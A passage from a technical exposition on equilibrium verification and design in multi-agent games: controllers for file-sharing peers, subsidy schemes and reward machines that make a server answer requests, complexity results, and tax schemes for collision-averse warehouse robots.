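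A peer that always uploads now achieves its goal, because either its partner always uploads too or the partner fails once and the controller serves the faithful peer from then on. Both peers therefore achieve their goals in every equilibrium, so the lockout never occurs. They upload in the same rounds, infinitely often, and no download ever breaks the rule. The controller needs its copy only to make its promise to serve a faithful peer credible, and never uses it on an equilibrium run.

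This shows that the negative answer of Kupferman and colleagues depends on how we read the download rule. If the rule must hold on every run, no solution exists, but formally it is part of a specification that has to hold only in equilibrium, so the stricter controller is a solution. Even then, a designer would hesitate to install it, since one lost connection would lock out a peer forever.

| Peer i can download in the next round if | Equilibrium runs | Do both always upload infinitely often? | Do both always download infinitely often? |
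|---|---|---|---|
| the other peer uploaded | all runs the controller allows | no | no |
| peer i uploaded | runs on which both upload infinitely often | yes | yes |
| either peer uploaded | runs on which at least one peer uploads infinitely often | no | yes |
| both uploaded, or the other once failed to upload when peer i did | runs on which the peers upload in the same rounds, infinitely often | yes | yes |

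None of these guarantees specifies how often a peer uploads, which matters to real users. In *RatFish*, Backes, Ciobotaru and Krohmer consider BitTorrent and similar protocols insecure against users who misuse them to download faster or upload less, and design a protocol with such users in mind. In the two-peer model, even a small cost of uploading has a strange effect.

### When no response is stable

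Suppose that, under the controller that lets a peer download after its own uploads, each peer receives 1 if it downloads infinitely often and 0 if it doesn't, minus 1/2^t for each upload in round t. A peer that starts in round 11 and uploads in every round after that loses 1/1,024 in total. Starting one round later halves this loss, but a peer that never starts receives 0.

Such a peer has no best strategy. If it uploads infinitely often, it can raise its payoff slightly by skipping its first upload. If it doesn't, it can get a payoff of almost 1 by switching to uploading infinitely often and starting late enough. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium, so any specification holds vacuously in all equilibria.

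In this case, the empty guarantee does no harm, since the controller gives the peers a reason to upload. But a controller can also exploit an empty guarantee, as one does in Léonard Brice's doctoral thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*. Payoffs in the thesis's example are discounted sums, so later rewards count for less. An agent waits in state a and can move to state b whenever it likes. If it moves after k rounds, the controller responds by forever repeating a cycle of k rounds in b and one in a third state, c. The rewards make it worthwhile for the agent to move eventually, but however long it plans to wait, it would do better to wait longer.

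The agent has no rational response, so the controller passes the non-cooperative test for any specification. This is the temptation of chaos from the first section, where Leader controlled nothing and the game already lacked an equilibrium. It is more worrying here because an algorithm that searches for a controller under which all equilibria are good could return one that eliminates the equilibria.

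The controller in this example needs infinite memory, because it has to remember k exactly and k has no upper limit. Brice shows that a finite-memory controller cannot do the same in a game where all payoffs are discounted sums, since the agents then always have a subgame-perfect response. (The peers above escape this result because their payoff combines a discounted cost with a goal about the infinite run.)

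When payoffs are long-run averages, the agents can lack a subgame-perfect response even to a controller that does nothing. In one example, Adélaïde and Barthélémy take turns, and each can pass or quit. Both earn 1 if Adélaïde quits and 2 if Barthélémy quits. If they pass forever, Adélaïde earns 0 and Barthélémy earns 3.

Suppose that Adélaïde's strategy, from some point on, is never to quit. Barthélémy then prefers to pass forever and earn 3. That leaves Adélaïde with 0, so she should quit. Suppose instead that she plans to quit at infinitely many of her turns. Just before each of these turns, Barthélémy should quit, because he earns 2 if he quits and only 1 if she does. But then she should pass the next time she had planned to quit and wait for him to quit, which earns her 2 instead of 1. Neither kind of plan is stable from every point in play, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

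The game does have Nash equilibria. Brice notes that mean-payoff games always have them when the agents take turns. In one equilibrium, Adélaïde quits at once because Barthélémy's strategy is never to quit, so waiting would earn her nothing.

### Responses that are as rational as possible

The simplest remedy is to require that an equilibrium exist. Unlike earlier definitions of the non-cooperative form, Kupferman and Shenwald's includes this requirement. When agents take turns and have LTL goals, the requirement changes nothing because an equilibrium always exists. It matters when agents act simultaneously and the game has three or more players, including the controller.

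Brice's controller fails the requirement, as it should. The harmless file-sharing controller with upload costs also fails, although every sensible peer would upload under that controller.

Brice's repair from the first section, which he calls achaotic verification, handles both cases correctly. It accepts responses that are subgame-perfect ε-equilibria, in which agents may forgo gains of up to ε. A smallest workable ε need not exist, so the general definition uses a limit. Each ε at which such responses exist has a worst payoff that Leader, the designer's side, can receive. Shrinking ε can only remove responses, so this worst payoff never falls. Leader's guaranteed value is the limit of this payoff as ε shrinks as far as the game allows.

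In the file-sharing game with upload costs, ε must be positive but can be arbitrarily small, because a peer can always come closer to a payoff of 1 by starting later. For any ε below 1, a peer that uploads only finitely often could gain more than ε by uploading infinitely often. Both peers therefore upload infinitely often in every response for such an ε, and the controller passes the test non-vacuously.

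In the game between Adélaïde and Barthélémy, the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists is 1. If both always plan to quit, Adélaïde could gain 1 by passing once, and Barthélémy could gain nothing. For any smaller ε, the argument that no equilibrium exists still holds, because each deviation in it gains 1. A designer who used ε = 1 would have to check the specification on every response in which nobody can gain more than 1.

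That is a large allowance in a game where payoffs range from 0 to 3. The repair selects the most rational responses available, but it doesn't show that real agents would settle for them. Agents who can each still gain a full unit might keep changing their strategies, and the definition doesn't cover what happens while they do.

The repair makes verification somewhat harder. Under the usual definition, checking a given finite-memory controller against subgame-perfect responses in mean-payoff games is coNP-complete, so every failure has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Brice proves that the repaired version is P^NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it if it can call a subroutine for NP problems, those in which every positive answer has such a proof.

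The algorithm first finds the smallest ε for which a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium exists. Brice shows that mean-payoff games always have a smallest such ε and that writing it down takes only polynomially many digits. An NP subroutine can determine whether an equilibrium exists for a given ε, so a binary search finds the smallest ε after polynomially many calls. One last call checks whether some equilibrium at that ε leaves Leader at or below the required payoff.

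He proves that no easier method works in general by turning a logical formula into a game in which the binary digits of the smallest ε give the formula's first satisfying assignment in dictionary order. Computing this ε is therefore as hard as finding that assignment.

### How hard it is to construct a controller

Constructing a controller is harder than checking one. For LTL goals, Fisman and colleagues proved that cooperative synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same class as classical synthesis. Kupferman and colleagues claimed the same for non-cooperative synthesis in 2016, but Kupferman and Shenwald report that a careful analysis of the 2016 algorithm yields only a triply exponential bound. They give a new algorithm that achieves the doubly exponential bound.

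They also measure how the running time depends on each part of the input:

| Part of the input | Cooperative form | Non-cooperative form |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the game graph | polynomial | polynomial |
| Length of the system's specification | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Length of the agents' goals | doubly exponential | doubly exponential |

Matching lower bounds for specifications and goals already hold with one controller and one agent that take turns. In the cooperative form, the system's specification has to hold only on the one run that the algorithm suggests, so handling it takes less computation than in classical synthesis. The agents' goals take more because the algorithm has to consider every way a dissatisfied agent might deviate. In the non-cooperative form, the algorithm has to examine all the runs that the controller allows and show, for each one that violates the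 specification, that some losing agent would have deviated from it.

Simultaneous moves complicate that last step. When agents take turns, the algorithm can assign to each bad run one agent, one point where it deviates, and one strategy that achieves its goal from there. When they act simultaneously, several combinations of actions can produce the same step of a run, and a different agent may have a reason to deviate from each. The algorithm therefore has to record, for each combination, which agent would deviate.

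Some of the complexity comes from LTL itself, as it did for verification. If each goal is instead a parity condition on a given graph, non-cooperative synthesis for Nash equilibria is in EXPTIME, and in PSPACE for a fixed number of players, according to Brice's survey of earlier results. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the known upper bounds are 2EXPTIME and EXPTIME respectively. The lower bounds do not match these, so faster algorithms may exist.

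The thesis leaves open whether any algorithm can decide non-cooperative synthesis for mean payoffs. Earlier work covers environments with a single agent, but little is known about environments with more than one. The question is open for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria, with or without the repair, even if the controller may use only finite memory.

Under the usual definition, a program can find a good finite-memory controller whenever one exists. It lists all finite-memory controllers and verifies each in turn, which is possible because verification is decidable. If no good controller exists, the program runs forever, so while it is still running, the designer can't tell whether there is one to find.

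The same search would work for the repaired definition if a controller never did better with infinite memory than with finite memory, which Brice considers a reasonable conjecture. The same claim is false under the usual definition, because a controller with infinite memory can win by leaving the agents without a rational response.

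## A server paid to answer requests

A designer who cannot rewrite the protocol or install a controller may still be able to change what the agents earn, as in road pricing. Najib and Perelli (2024), in *Synthesis of Reward Machines for Multi-Agent Equilibrium Design*, mention London's low-emission zone as a case where an authority cannot enforce a rule about who drives where but can change what a trip costs.

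Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2019), in *Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games*, call the general problem equilibrium design. An outside principal adds payments to a given game so that some or all of its equilibria satisfy a specification. In mechanism design, the older field in economics, the designer writes the game from scratch and usually judges the result by the players' payoffs. In equilibrium design, the principal cares mainly about a temporal property that the players ignore.

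### Payments and budgets

The agents in this model have no LTL goals. In every state s, agent i collects a whole number w_i(s), and it wants the highest mean payoff, the limit of

(w_i(s_0) + w_i(s_1) + … + w_i(s_(n−1))) / n

as n grows. Strategies are finite machines, so every run ends in a loop, and the mean payoff is the average over that loop. Whatever happens before the loop doesn't count.

A subsidy scheme κ promises agent i an extra κ_i(s) every time the system visits state s. These amounts are whole numbers and never negative. The cost of the scheme is

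cost(κ) = Σ_i Σ_s κ_i(s),

summed over all agents and all states, and it must not exceed the principal's budget β. Given a game, a budget and an LTL specification φ, there are two versions of the problem:

- **Weak implementation:** is there a scheme within the budget under which φ holds on some Nash equilibrium run?
- **Strong implementation:** is there a scheme within the budget under which a Nash equilibrium exists and φ holds on every Nash equilibrium run?

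For a fixed scheme, these are E-Nash and A-Nash, except that the strong version rules out vacuous answers.

The cost formula counts each promised payment once, however often the system visits the state it applies to, so it measures the total promised rather than what the principal spends. Najib and Perelli call this a budget for total commitment. In their own model, the budget instead limits what the principal may pay in a single round.

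### One server, two jobs

The examples in this section are hand derivations, not published results. In each round, a server either runs a batch job, for a payoff of 2, or answers a request, for a payoff of 0. It can switch freely between the two. The server is the only agent, so a Nash equilibrium is a strategy with the highest possible mean payoff.

The principal wants the server to answer requests infinitely often (GF answer). Without a subsidy, the server settles on the batch job, which gives it an average payoff of 2. Any loop that contains an answer averages less, so from some point on the server answers no requests and its clients starve.

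| Subsidy on answering | Optimal runs | GF answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | the server eventually does only batch jobs | on none |
| 2 | all possible runs | on some |
| 3 | the server eventually only answers | on all |

With a subsidy of 2, the server is indifferent, so it may answer every request or none. A budget of 2 is therefore enough for weak implementation, but strong implementation takes 3. The cost of the scheme with a subsidy of 3 is 3, even though the principal pays out 3 in almost every round forever.

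Finite memory matters here because a server with unlimited memory could answer in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These answers become so rare that its average stays at 2, so GF answer would hold on an optimal run without a subsidy.

### When both jobs have to be done

The subsidy of 3 leads the server to answer requests, but it starves the batch job. Suppose the principal wants both done infinitely often, written GF batch ∧ GF answer.

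No fixed subsidy on the two states guarantees that the server keeps doing both jobs. If the jobs pay different amounts after the subsidy, the server eventually does only the better-paid one. If they pay the same, every run is optimal, including those on which the server does only one job. A budget of 2 is therefore enough for weak implementation, but no budget is enough for strong implementation.

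Now suppose the principal pays 5 for an answer given directly after a batch step, and nothing for any other answer. If the server alternates between the jobs, it earns 2, 5, 2, 5 and so on, an average of 3.5. It averages 2 if it does only batch jobs and 0 if it only answers.

To check the other possibilities, take any loop with b batch steps and a answers, k of which directly follow a batch step. Compared with 3.5 per round, it earns

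2b + 5k − 3.5(a + b) = −1.5(b − k) − 3.5(a − k).

Each bonus uses up one batch step and one answer, so neither bracket is negative. No loop averages more than 3.5, and a loop reaches 3.5 only if a = b = k, which means the server strictly alternates between the two jobs. So on every optimal run, the server eventually does each job every second round.

The bonus works because it depends on the previous round as well as the current state. Najib and Perelli call such a scheme a reward machine, which is a finite-state machine that reads the run as it unfolds and sets each payment. A fixed subsidy scheme is a reward machine with one internal state. The bonus needs two, to record whether the server has just done a batch step.

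A modeller could get the same result by splitting the answering state in two, one for answers after a batch step and one for all other answers, and putting a fixed subsidy of 5 on the first. So the negative result depends on what the model's states record, and a principal who may refine the model doesn't need a new kind of payment.

Another common translation puts an extra state in the middle of every transition to carry that transition's payment. Every run then takes twice as many steps, which halves all averages (*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, 2026). The server would still choose the same runs, because it would compare 1.75 with 1 instead of 3.5 with 2, but any fixed threshold has to be halved too. Formulas that contain X also change meaning, because the next state is now an inserted one.

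### Paying less for rarer answers

A bonus of 5 is larger than necessary. With a bonus of 3, alternating is worth 2.5 on average, which is still more than 2, and the principal spends 1.5 per round.

With more memory, the principal can spend less. Suppose it pays 3 for an answer only after at least k consecutive batch steps. The server's best loop is then k batch steps followed by one answer, which averages 2 + 1/(k + 1) per round. The server still does both jobs infinitely often, and the principal spends only 3/(k + 1) per round. With k = 99, that is 0.03, but a client may wait a hundred rounds for an answer. There is no cheapest scheme, because a larger k always costs less, and a principal that pays nothing gets no answers in the long run.

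Najib and Perelli find the same obstacle in the general case. Their principal's net payoff is its own mean payoff minus everything it pays out. It wants to raise this net payoff by more than a given amount, either in its best equilibrium (weak improvement) or in its worst (strong improvement). Since the optimum may require infinite memory, they look for finite machines that come within any chosen distance of it. Both improvement problems are in P^NP, as is the repaired verification problem in the previous section.

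Subtracting the payments makes the model more realistic. A principal that also loses from slow service can include that loss in its payoff and weigh it against the cost of the bonus. The formula GF answer can't express this trade-off.

### Equilibria when agents earn payoffs

With several agents, an equilibrium no longer has to give any of them its highest possible payoff. Punishing an agent now means holding down its mean payoff, rather than making its LTL goal fail. The punishment value pun_i(s) is the highest mean payoff that agent i can achieve from state s when all the others work against it.

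Gutierrez and colleagues prove that a run that ends in a loop is a Nash equilibrium run exactly when each agent i has a level z_i, chosen from its punishment values, that meets two conditions:

- At every step of the run, whatever agent i does on its own, the next state has a punishment value for i of at most z_i.
- Agent i's mean payoff on the run is at least z_i.

The argument is the same as for LTL goals, except that we must check every agent, not only those whose goals fail, because any agent might get a higher payoff by changing its strategy.

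Suppose two servers each choose a job in every round. A batch step pays 2 and an answer pays 0, as before. Each server also earns 3 whenever the other one answers, because satisfied clients bring business to both. If both do batch jobs, they earn 2 each, and if both answer, they earn 3 each. If only one answers, it earns 0 and the other earns 5.

A server whose partner never answers can still earn 2 by doing batch jobs, so its punishment value is 2 in every state. The equilibrium runs are exactly those on which each server's average payoff is at least 2. They include a run on which both servers always answer and a run on which neither ever does. The specification requires both servers to answer infinitely often, and some equilibrium runs satisfy it, so weak implementation needs no budget.

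For strong implementation, suppose the principal pays each server c for every answer.

| c | Punishment value | Equilibrium runs that break the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2 | from some point on, neither server answers |
| 2 | 2 | all possible runs that break it |
| 3, 4 or 5 | c | from some point on, one server always answers and the other never does |
| 6 | 6 | none |

In the rows for 3, 4 and 5, answering pays a server more in any single round than a batch step, whatever the other server does. Surprisingly, one server can still do batch jobs forever and earn 5 while its partner answers. It would earn more by answering too, but its partner's strategy is to stop answering if it starts, and it would then average only c, which is at most 5.

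At c = 6, this threat no longer works. Each server can secure 6 by always answering, and a server that stops answering for good earns at most 5. By the forcing lemma, applied to payoffs, an agent earns at least what it can force in every equilibrium. A principal can therefore guarantee a specification by ensuring that every run that breaks it gives some agent less than that agent can force. To do so here, the principal had to offer more than the servers might give each other, not just more than the batch job.

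Each server answers in two of the four states, so the scheme with c = 6 costs 6 × 2 × 2 = 24.

### How an algorithm finds the payments

For weak implementation, Gutierrez and colleagues give a procedure with five steps.

1. Guess a subsidy scheme within the budget. For each agent, also guess a state whose punishment value will serve as its level, and a strategy with which the others punish it.
2. Add the subsidies to the agents' payoffs.
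3. Compute each agent's level. The punishing strategy is fixed, so this is an optimisation problem for one agent, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time.
4. Delete every state where some agent's punishment value is above its level, and every combination of actions from which a deviation could lead to such a state.
5. Search what is left for a run that satisfies the specification and gives every agent at least its level.

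(The published description of step 4 has the inequality the wrong way round. For the single server, whose punishment value is the same in both states, it would delete the whole graph.)

With m agent-state pairs, the algorithm may have to try (β + m)! / (β! m!) schemes within budget β. This is 10 schemes for the single server with a budget of 3, and 10,518,300 for the two servers with a budget of 24.

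Strong implementation changes only the last step. Some run must give every agent its level, and no such run may violate the specification. The second check must cover every combination of levels, as it does in the proof for GR(1) specifications, but the published pseudocode checks only the combination it guessed. In the game between Adélaïde and Barthélémy, it could guess a level of 2 for both and wrongly confirm that Barthélémy quits in every equilibrium, because it never checks the one in which Adélaïde quits at once and both earn 1.

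These are the complexity results for both kinds of specification:

| Question | LTL specification | GR(1) specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weak implementation | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Strong implementation | PSPACE-complete | Σ₂^P-complete |
| Smallest budget, weak | FPSPACE-complete | FP^NP-complete |
| Smallest budget, strong | FPSPACE-complete | FP^Σ₂^P-complete |
| Is b the smallest budget? (weak) | PSPACE-complete | D^P-complete |
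| Is b the smallest budget? (strong) | PSPACE-complete | D₂^P-complete |
| Is the cheapest scheme unique? (weak) | PSPACE-complete | Δ₂^P-complete |
| Is the cheapest scheme unique? (strong) | PSPACE-complete | Δ₃^P-complete |

Σ₂^P contains the problems that an NP procedure can solve with a subroutine for NP problems. The other classes in the right-hand column combine such subroutines in various ways, and an F at the front means the answer is a number rather than just yes or no. For instance, the algorithm finds the smallest budget by running a binary search and solving the implementation problem at each step.

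Finding the smallest budget for a GR(1) specification is hard even with one agent. In the proof, the agent can travel between cities or rest forever in a state where it receives M. It receives M − c for arriving in a city by a road of length c, so the principal has to add c to make the trip worthwhile. The smallest budget that keeps the agent visiting every city is the length of the shortest tour, so finding it means solving the travelling salesman problem.

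### Why payoffs are easier than LTL goals

The principal can search for a good subsidy scheme in PSPACE when the game has payoffs, whereas even checking a fixed game with LTL goals is 2EXPTIME-complete. There are three reasons for this difference.

A payoff is a number attached to a state, so it doesn't need the kind of automaton that EVE builds for an LTL goal. The size of that automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the goal.

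Punishment is also simpler with mean payoffs. Deciding whether the others can make an agent's LTL goal fail is 2EXPTIME-complete even with two players. The corresponding question about a mean payoff is in both NP and coNP. The punishers need no memory, so their strategy only has to assign an action to each state, which makes it short enough to guess and quick to check.

The specification matters only in the final search for a run. For an LTL specification, this search takes polynomial space. For a GR(1) specification, Gutierrez and colleagues replace it with linear programs, which take polynomial time. Each transition has a variable that counts how often the loop uses it. The constraints require the loop to enter and leave each state equally often, give every agent at least its level, and visit the states that the specification requires. The calculation that compared the server's loops with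 3.5 was a small version of this.

Even with subsidies, weak implementation is in the same complexity classes that Gutierrez and colleagues found for E-Nash with mean payoffs, because a subsidy scheme is short enough for a nondeterministic algorithm to guess along with the rest of the solution.

### Paying with the agents' welfare in mind

Nothing so far stops a principal from spending its whole budget on one agent and leaving the rest with very little. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2024) add a minimum level of welfare in an extended version of the work, *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints*, first submitted in 2023. They define utilitarian welfare as the sum of the agents' mean payoffs and egalitarian welfare as the lowest of those payoffs. They cite John Rawls's veil of ignorance in support of the egalitarian measure, since the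 agents don't know in advance which scheme the principal will choose.

The principal now needs a scheme that implements the specification and keeps welfare at or above a threshold t in every equilibrium. With c = 6, this condition holds for the two servers at an egalitarian threshold of 6 and a utilitarian threshold of 12. In the worst equilibrium, each server answers in four rounds out of seven and earns exactly 6. If both always answer, they earn 9 each.

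For utilitarian welfare, the algorithm adds a dummy agent that makes no choices and whose payoff is the sum of all the others. For egalitarian welfare, it requires every agent's payoff to reach the threshold t. Gutierrez and colleagues report that adding the threshold does not change the complexity. Weak and strong implementation both remain PSPACE-complete for LTL specifications. For GR(1) specifications, weak implementation remains NP-complete and strong implementation remains Σ₂^P-complete.

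The proofs, however, use a weaker condition than the definition. It requires only one equilibrium that satisfies the specification with enough welfare or, in the strong version, that every equilibrium reaching the welfare threshold satisfies the specification. Suppose the two servers receive no subsidy and the utilitarian threshold is 6. There is an equilibrium in which both always answer, and its total welfare is 3 + 3 = 6, so both versions accept a scheme that pays nothing. But there is also an equilibrium in which neither server ever answers, which has a total welfare of only 4 and violates the specification.

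Checking every equilibrium against the threshold repairs the argument for LTL specifications and for strong implementation of GR(1) specifications, and the problems stay in the stated complexity classes. For weak implementation of GR(1) specifications, this check adds a condition on all equilibria, so the argument no longer shows that the problem is in NP. The NP result holds if it is enough for one equilibrium to meet both the specification and the threshold.

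### How much the principal has to know

Both versions of the work assume that the principal knows the whole game, including what every agent earns in every state. By contrast, *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026) notes that mechanism design typically assumes the manager doesn't know how much the agents value what they receive.

The single server shows what a mistake costs. Suppose the principal believes that a batch step pays 2, but it really pays w.

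| Payment | Intended effect | Works if |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for every answer | both jobs possible | w = 2 |
| 3 for every answer | requests guaranteed | w < 3 |
| 3 for an answer after a batch step | both jobs guaranteed | −3 < w < 3 |
| 5 for an answer after a batch step | both jobs guaranteed | −5 < w < 5 |

Weak implementation is fragile here in a way that isn't apparent from its definition, because a scheme that relies on indifference fails at the slightest error. The cheapest scheme is therefore the least robust. The bonus of 5, which looked wasteful when the principal knew everything, provides a margin for error.

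It is harder for a principal to use payments to protect against options it doesn't know about. Suppose the server also has a private job that pays 4. Alternating between the batch job and answering for the bonus of 5 averages only 3.5, so the server does only the private job, and both the requests and the batch job starve. If the principal pays the bonus for any answer that follows a round without an answer, the server alternates between its private job and answering, for an average of 4.5. The requests then keep getting answered, but the batch job still starves.

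A principal can try to learn information it lacks. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026), a planner interacts with the same agents over many seasons. It chooses each season's incentives based on the behaviour it observed in earlier seasons, and the agents then play an equilibrium of that season's game. Similarly, the server's principal could start with a small bonus and raise it by 1 each season until the server begins to alternate.

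This works if the server cares only about the current season. A server that cares about its average payoff over all seasons has a reason to wait, because a finite stretch of low earnings doesn't affect that average and a bonus accepted later would be higher forever. If the principal keeps raising its offer without limit, the server has no best time to accept, just as the peers in the previous section had no best time to start uploading. If the offer has a known ceiling, the server waits until the principal reaches it.

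*Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (2019) studies a single agent in an environment that involves chance, and computes the cheapest incentives that make the agent's optimal behaviour satisfy a formula with the highest possible probability. It also examines when the principal can keep its objective secret from the agent, and gives an example in which it can't. It covers only formulas that a finite stretch of a run can establish, such as F answer, so it doesn't cover starvation freedom.

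The model also assumes that agents care only about payoff. Hyland and Gutierrez (2023), in *Incentive Engineering for Concurrent Games*, study agents that pursue an LTL goal first and consider costs second, under taxes that are fixed or vary with circumstances. Such an agent will not give up a goal it can achieve, however high the tax. Hyland, Mittelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive Design for Rational Agents*, allow more gradual preferences, in which a temporal formula can be partly satisfied instead of only true or false.

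Hyland's doctoral dissertation, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drops two of the strongest assumptions. One part studies a principal that sees only some of what happens and has to base its contracts on that. Such a principal could not pay the server's bonus if it couldn't tell a batch step from an idle round. Another part replaces perfectly rational agents with agents that incur a cost when they change their habits and beliefs. Such a server might keep doing batch jobs even when alternating pays more, and the principal would have to pay for the change of habit as well as for the answers.

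## Robots that must not collide

The server in the previous section maximises only its payoff, so a principal can steer it with payments alone. Few designers would want a warehouse robot like that, because it would drive into another robot whenever doing so raised its payoff. A safer robot puts avoiding collisions ahead of any payment. Whether this keeps two robots from colliding depends on their other goals and on the floor plan.

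### Two robots in opposite corners

In the 2020 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues place two robots in opposite corners of a square grid with obstacles, which represents a warehouse floor. In every round, each robot moves one cell north, south, east or west. It can't stand still, leave the grid or enter a cell with an obstacle. Each robot's only goal is to reach the corner where the other one started, written F far_i for robot i. The designer's specification is G ¬crash, which forbids the robots from being in the same cell at the same time.

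The goals don't mention collisions, and in this model a collision doesn't stop anyone. Each robot can therefore force its goal by driving to its far corner, as long as the obstacles leave a way through. By the forcing lemma, both robots arrive in every equilibrium. Conversely, every possible run on which both arrive is an equilibrium run. (The analyses of grids here and below are hand derivations, except where a source is named.)

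To find out whether some equilibrium is safe, one can delete all the states in which the robots share a cell and search the rest for a run in which both arrive. No search is needed to find out whether every equilibrium is safe. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, opposite corners have the same colour and every move takes a robot to a cell of the other colour, so the robots are always on the same colour and an even number of steps apart. Once both have arrived, they can drive towards each other and meet halfway. The answer to A-Nash is therefore no in every layout where both robots can arrive, even if a safe equilibrium exists.

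Gutierrez and colleagues show one 4 by 4 layout that has a safe equilibrium and one that doesn't. In the second, only one robot has a place to move back and forth until the other has passed.

A single corridor of five cells is a simpler example. The robots start four steps apart, and in each round the gap either stays the same or changes by two, so they can't pass each other without first being in the same cell. Collision-free runs are possible, since both robots can move back and forth near their own ends forever, but rational robots always collide because no equilibrium produces such a run.

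### How the running time grows

Gutierrez and colleagues timed EVE on grids from 3 by 3 to 10 by 10, with five random layouts for each size. These are the averages for the smaller grids:

| Grid | Obstacles | States | Transitions | Non-emptiness (seconds) | E-Nash (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 3 | 15 | 44 | 0.44 | 1.21 |
| 4 × 4 | 6 | 40 | 150 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| 5 × 5 | 10 | 94 | 398 | 4.73 | 22.51 |
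| 6 × 6 | 15 | 155 | 655 | 9.53 | 32.32 |
| 7 × 7 | 21 | 228 | 994 | 17.69 | 48.90 |

At 10 by 10, with 45 obstacles, the average is 916 states, and EVE could still decide non-emptiness.

The time for E-Nash grows 14-fold between the 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 grids, while the time for non-emptiness grows fivefold. The model stores each coordinate in binary, and a fifth row or column requires a third bit. The safety formula compares the robots' positions bit by bit, so its automaton grows with every extra bit. The search described above doesn't need an automaton for the safety formula, so it would avoid this growth.

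Gutierrez and colleagues report sizes and times for this experiment, but not EVE's answers. However, the smallest 3 by 3 layout had 13 states, the same number as two robots have in a corridor of five cells (nine with both on one colour and four with both on the other). The test therefore included at least one layout in which no equilibrium is safe.

### Adding "never collide" to the goals

If each robot instead has the goal F far_i ∧ G ¬crash, collisions in the corridor are no longer certain, but they are still possible. Neither robot can achieve this goal on any run, so every possible run is an equilibrium run.

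On an empty 3 by 3 grid, both robots can achieve the new goal by driving round opposite sides. But each can also deny the other its goal by guarding its own starting corner. If robot 2 repeatedly steps off its corner and back, it is on the corner in every even round. Because of the colours, robot 1 can only be there in an even round, so it either stays away or collides.

This threat can make a collision an equilibrium outcome. Suppose both robots head for the centre and collide there in round 2. If robot 1 swerves in that round instead, it is at least two steps from its far corner, while robot 2, in the centre, is exactly two steps from that corner. Robot 2 can therefore reach the corner no later than robot 1 and guard it. If robot 1 swerves in round 1, robot 2 is even better placed. The same holds with the roles reversed, so neither robot can gain by deviating.

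In another equilibrium, both robots guard their own starting corners forever. This is safe, but neither robot gets across.

A robot can guard a corner, but it cannot force a collision. On the empty grid, every cell has at least two exits. Once robot 2 has fixed its strategy, its next cell is determined, so robot 1 can take an exit that leads elsewhere. If each robot's whole goal is G ¬crash, neither can punish the other by forcing a crash, so they never collide in equilibrium.

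A dead end changes this. In the corridor, robot 2 can drive straight at robot 1, which must either meet it in the middle or retreat to its own end. If robot 1 retreats, it has only one exit, and robot 2 hits it one round later, in round 3. The robots may therefore collide in the middle in equilibrium, even with the goal G ¬crash.

| Goal of robot i | Safe equilibria on the empty 3 × 3 grid | Safe equilibria in the corridor |
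|---|---|---|
| F far_i | some | none |
| F far_i ∧ G ¬crash | some | some |
| G ¬crash | all | some |

If the robots were allowed to stand still, a robot in a dead end would gain a second option, but two neighbouring robots could then swap cells, which is a head-on collision that G ¬crash doesn't forbid. If the specification forbids swaps too, a robot can again be trapped in the dead end.

The guarantee on the empty grid also depends on equilibrium. An opponent that happens to guess every move correctly hits robot 1 by round 3. Robot 1 can't guarantee its own safety, so a designer who expects faulty or malicious robots needs stronger protection than a change of goals.

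### Goals first, costs second

A robot whose only goal is to avoid collisions has no reason to do any work. In the taxation model of Hyland and Gutierrez, a principal gives it a reason by taxing actions. The principal can't change the agents' goals, which are LTL formulas. The tax on an action may depend on the state and on what the other agents do in the same round.

Let C_i(ρ) be agent i's average cost per round on the run ρ, and let c*_i be the highest cost it could incur in a single round. Its utility is

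u_i(ρ) = 1 + c*_i − C_i(ρ) if ρ satisfies its goal,

u_i(ρ) = −C_i(ρ) otherwise.

The average cost is never above c*_i, so an agent that achieves its goal has a utility of at least 1, and an agent that fails has a utility of at most 0. For example, if the maximum cost is 10, a safe run with an average cost of 10 has a utility of 1, and a run with a collision and an average cost of 0 has a utility of 0.

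A tax can't reverse this order, because it raises c*_i along with the costs. It affects only the choice between runs that are equally good for the goal. This holds only if c*_i includes the tax. If c*_i stayed at an old value of 0, a safe run taxed at 2 per round would be worth −1, and the robot would prefer an untaxed collision.

The protection is an assumption about what the robots want. Taxes can't instil it in a robot that lacks it.

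### Getting the robots to pick apples

Hyland and Gutierrez illustrate the model with two robots that can pick apples in an orchard and deliver them to a basket. Both have the goal G ¬crash, and initially no action costs anything. The game then has infinitely many equilibria, and nothing suggests that the robots will choose one in which they pick apples. The principal can try to use taxes to eliminate the equilibria in which they don't.

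Hyland and Gutierrez don't specify the taxes, but the empty 3 by 3 grid is small enough for us to specify them. We place the basket in robot 1's starting corner and the apple tree in robot 2's. The principal wants each robot to deliver apples infinitely often (GF deliver_1 ∧ GF deliver_2).

Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 every round it doesn't deliver an apple. A trip from the basket to the tree and back takes eight rounds, so the lowest average cost is 7/8. Both robots can achieve this by circling the edge of the grid in the same direction, always four steps apart. This is an equilibrium, since neither can lower its average cost further.

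In a bad equilibrium, robot 1 guards the basket and robot 2 guards the tree, and both pay a tax of 1 forever. Robot 1 can't get an apple and robot 2 can't deliver one without a collision. Either would save tax by getting past the other, but both put avoiding a collision above any saving. This priority keeps them safe, but it also makes it easy for each to block the other.

A tax that depends on the robots' past moves removes this equilibrium. As long as both robots circle the edge in the prescribed direction, neither pays. The first to leave the route pays 1 in every later round, and the other never pays. If both leave in the same round, both pay.

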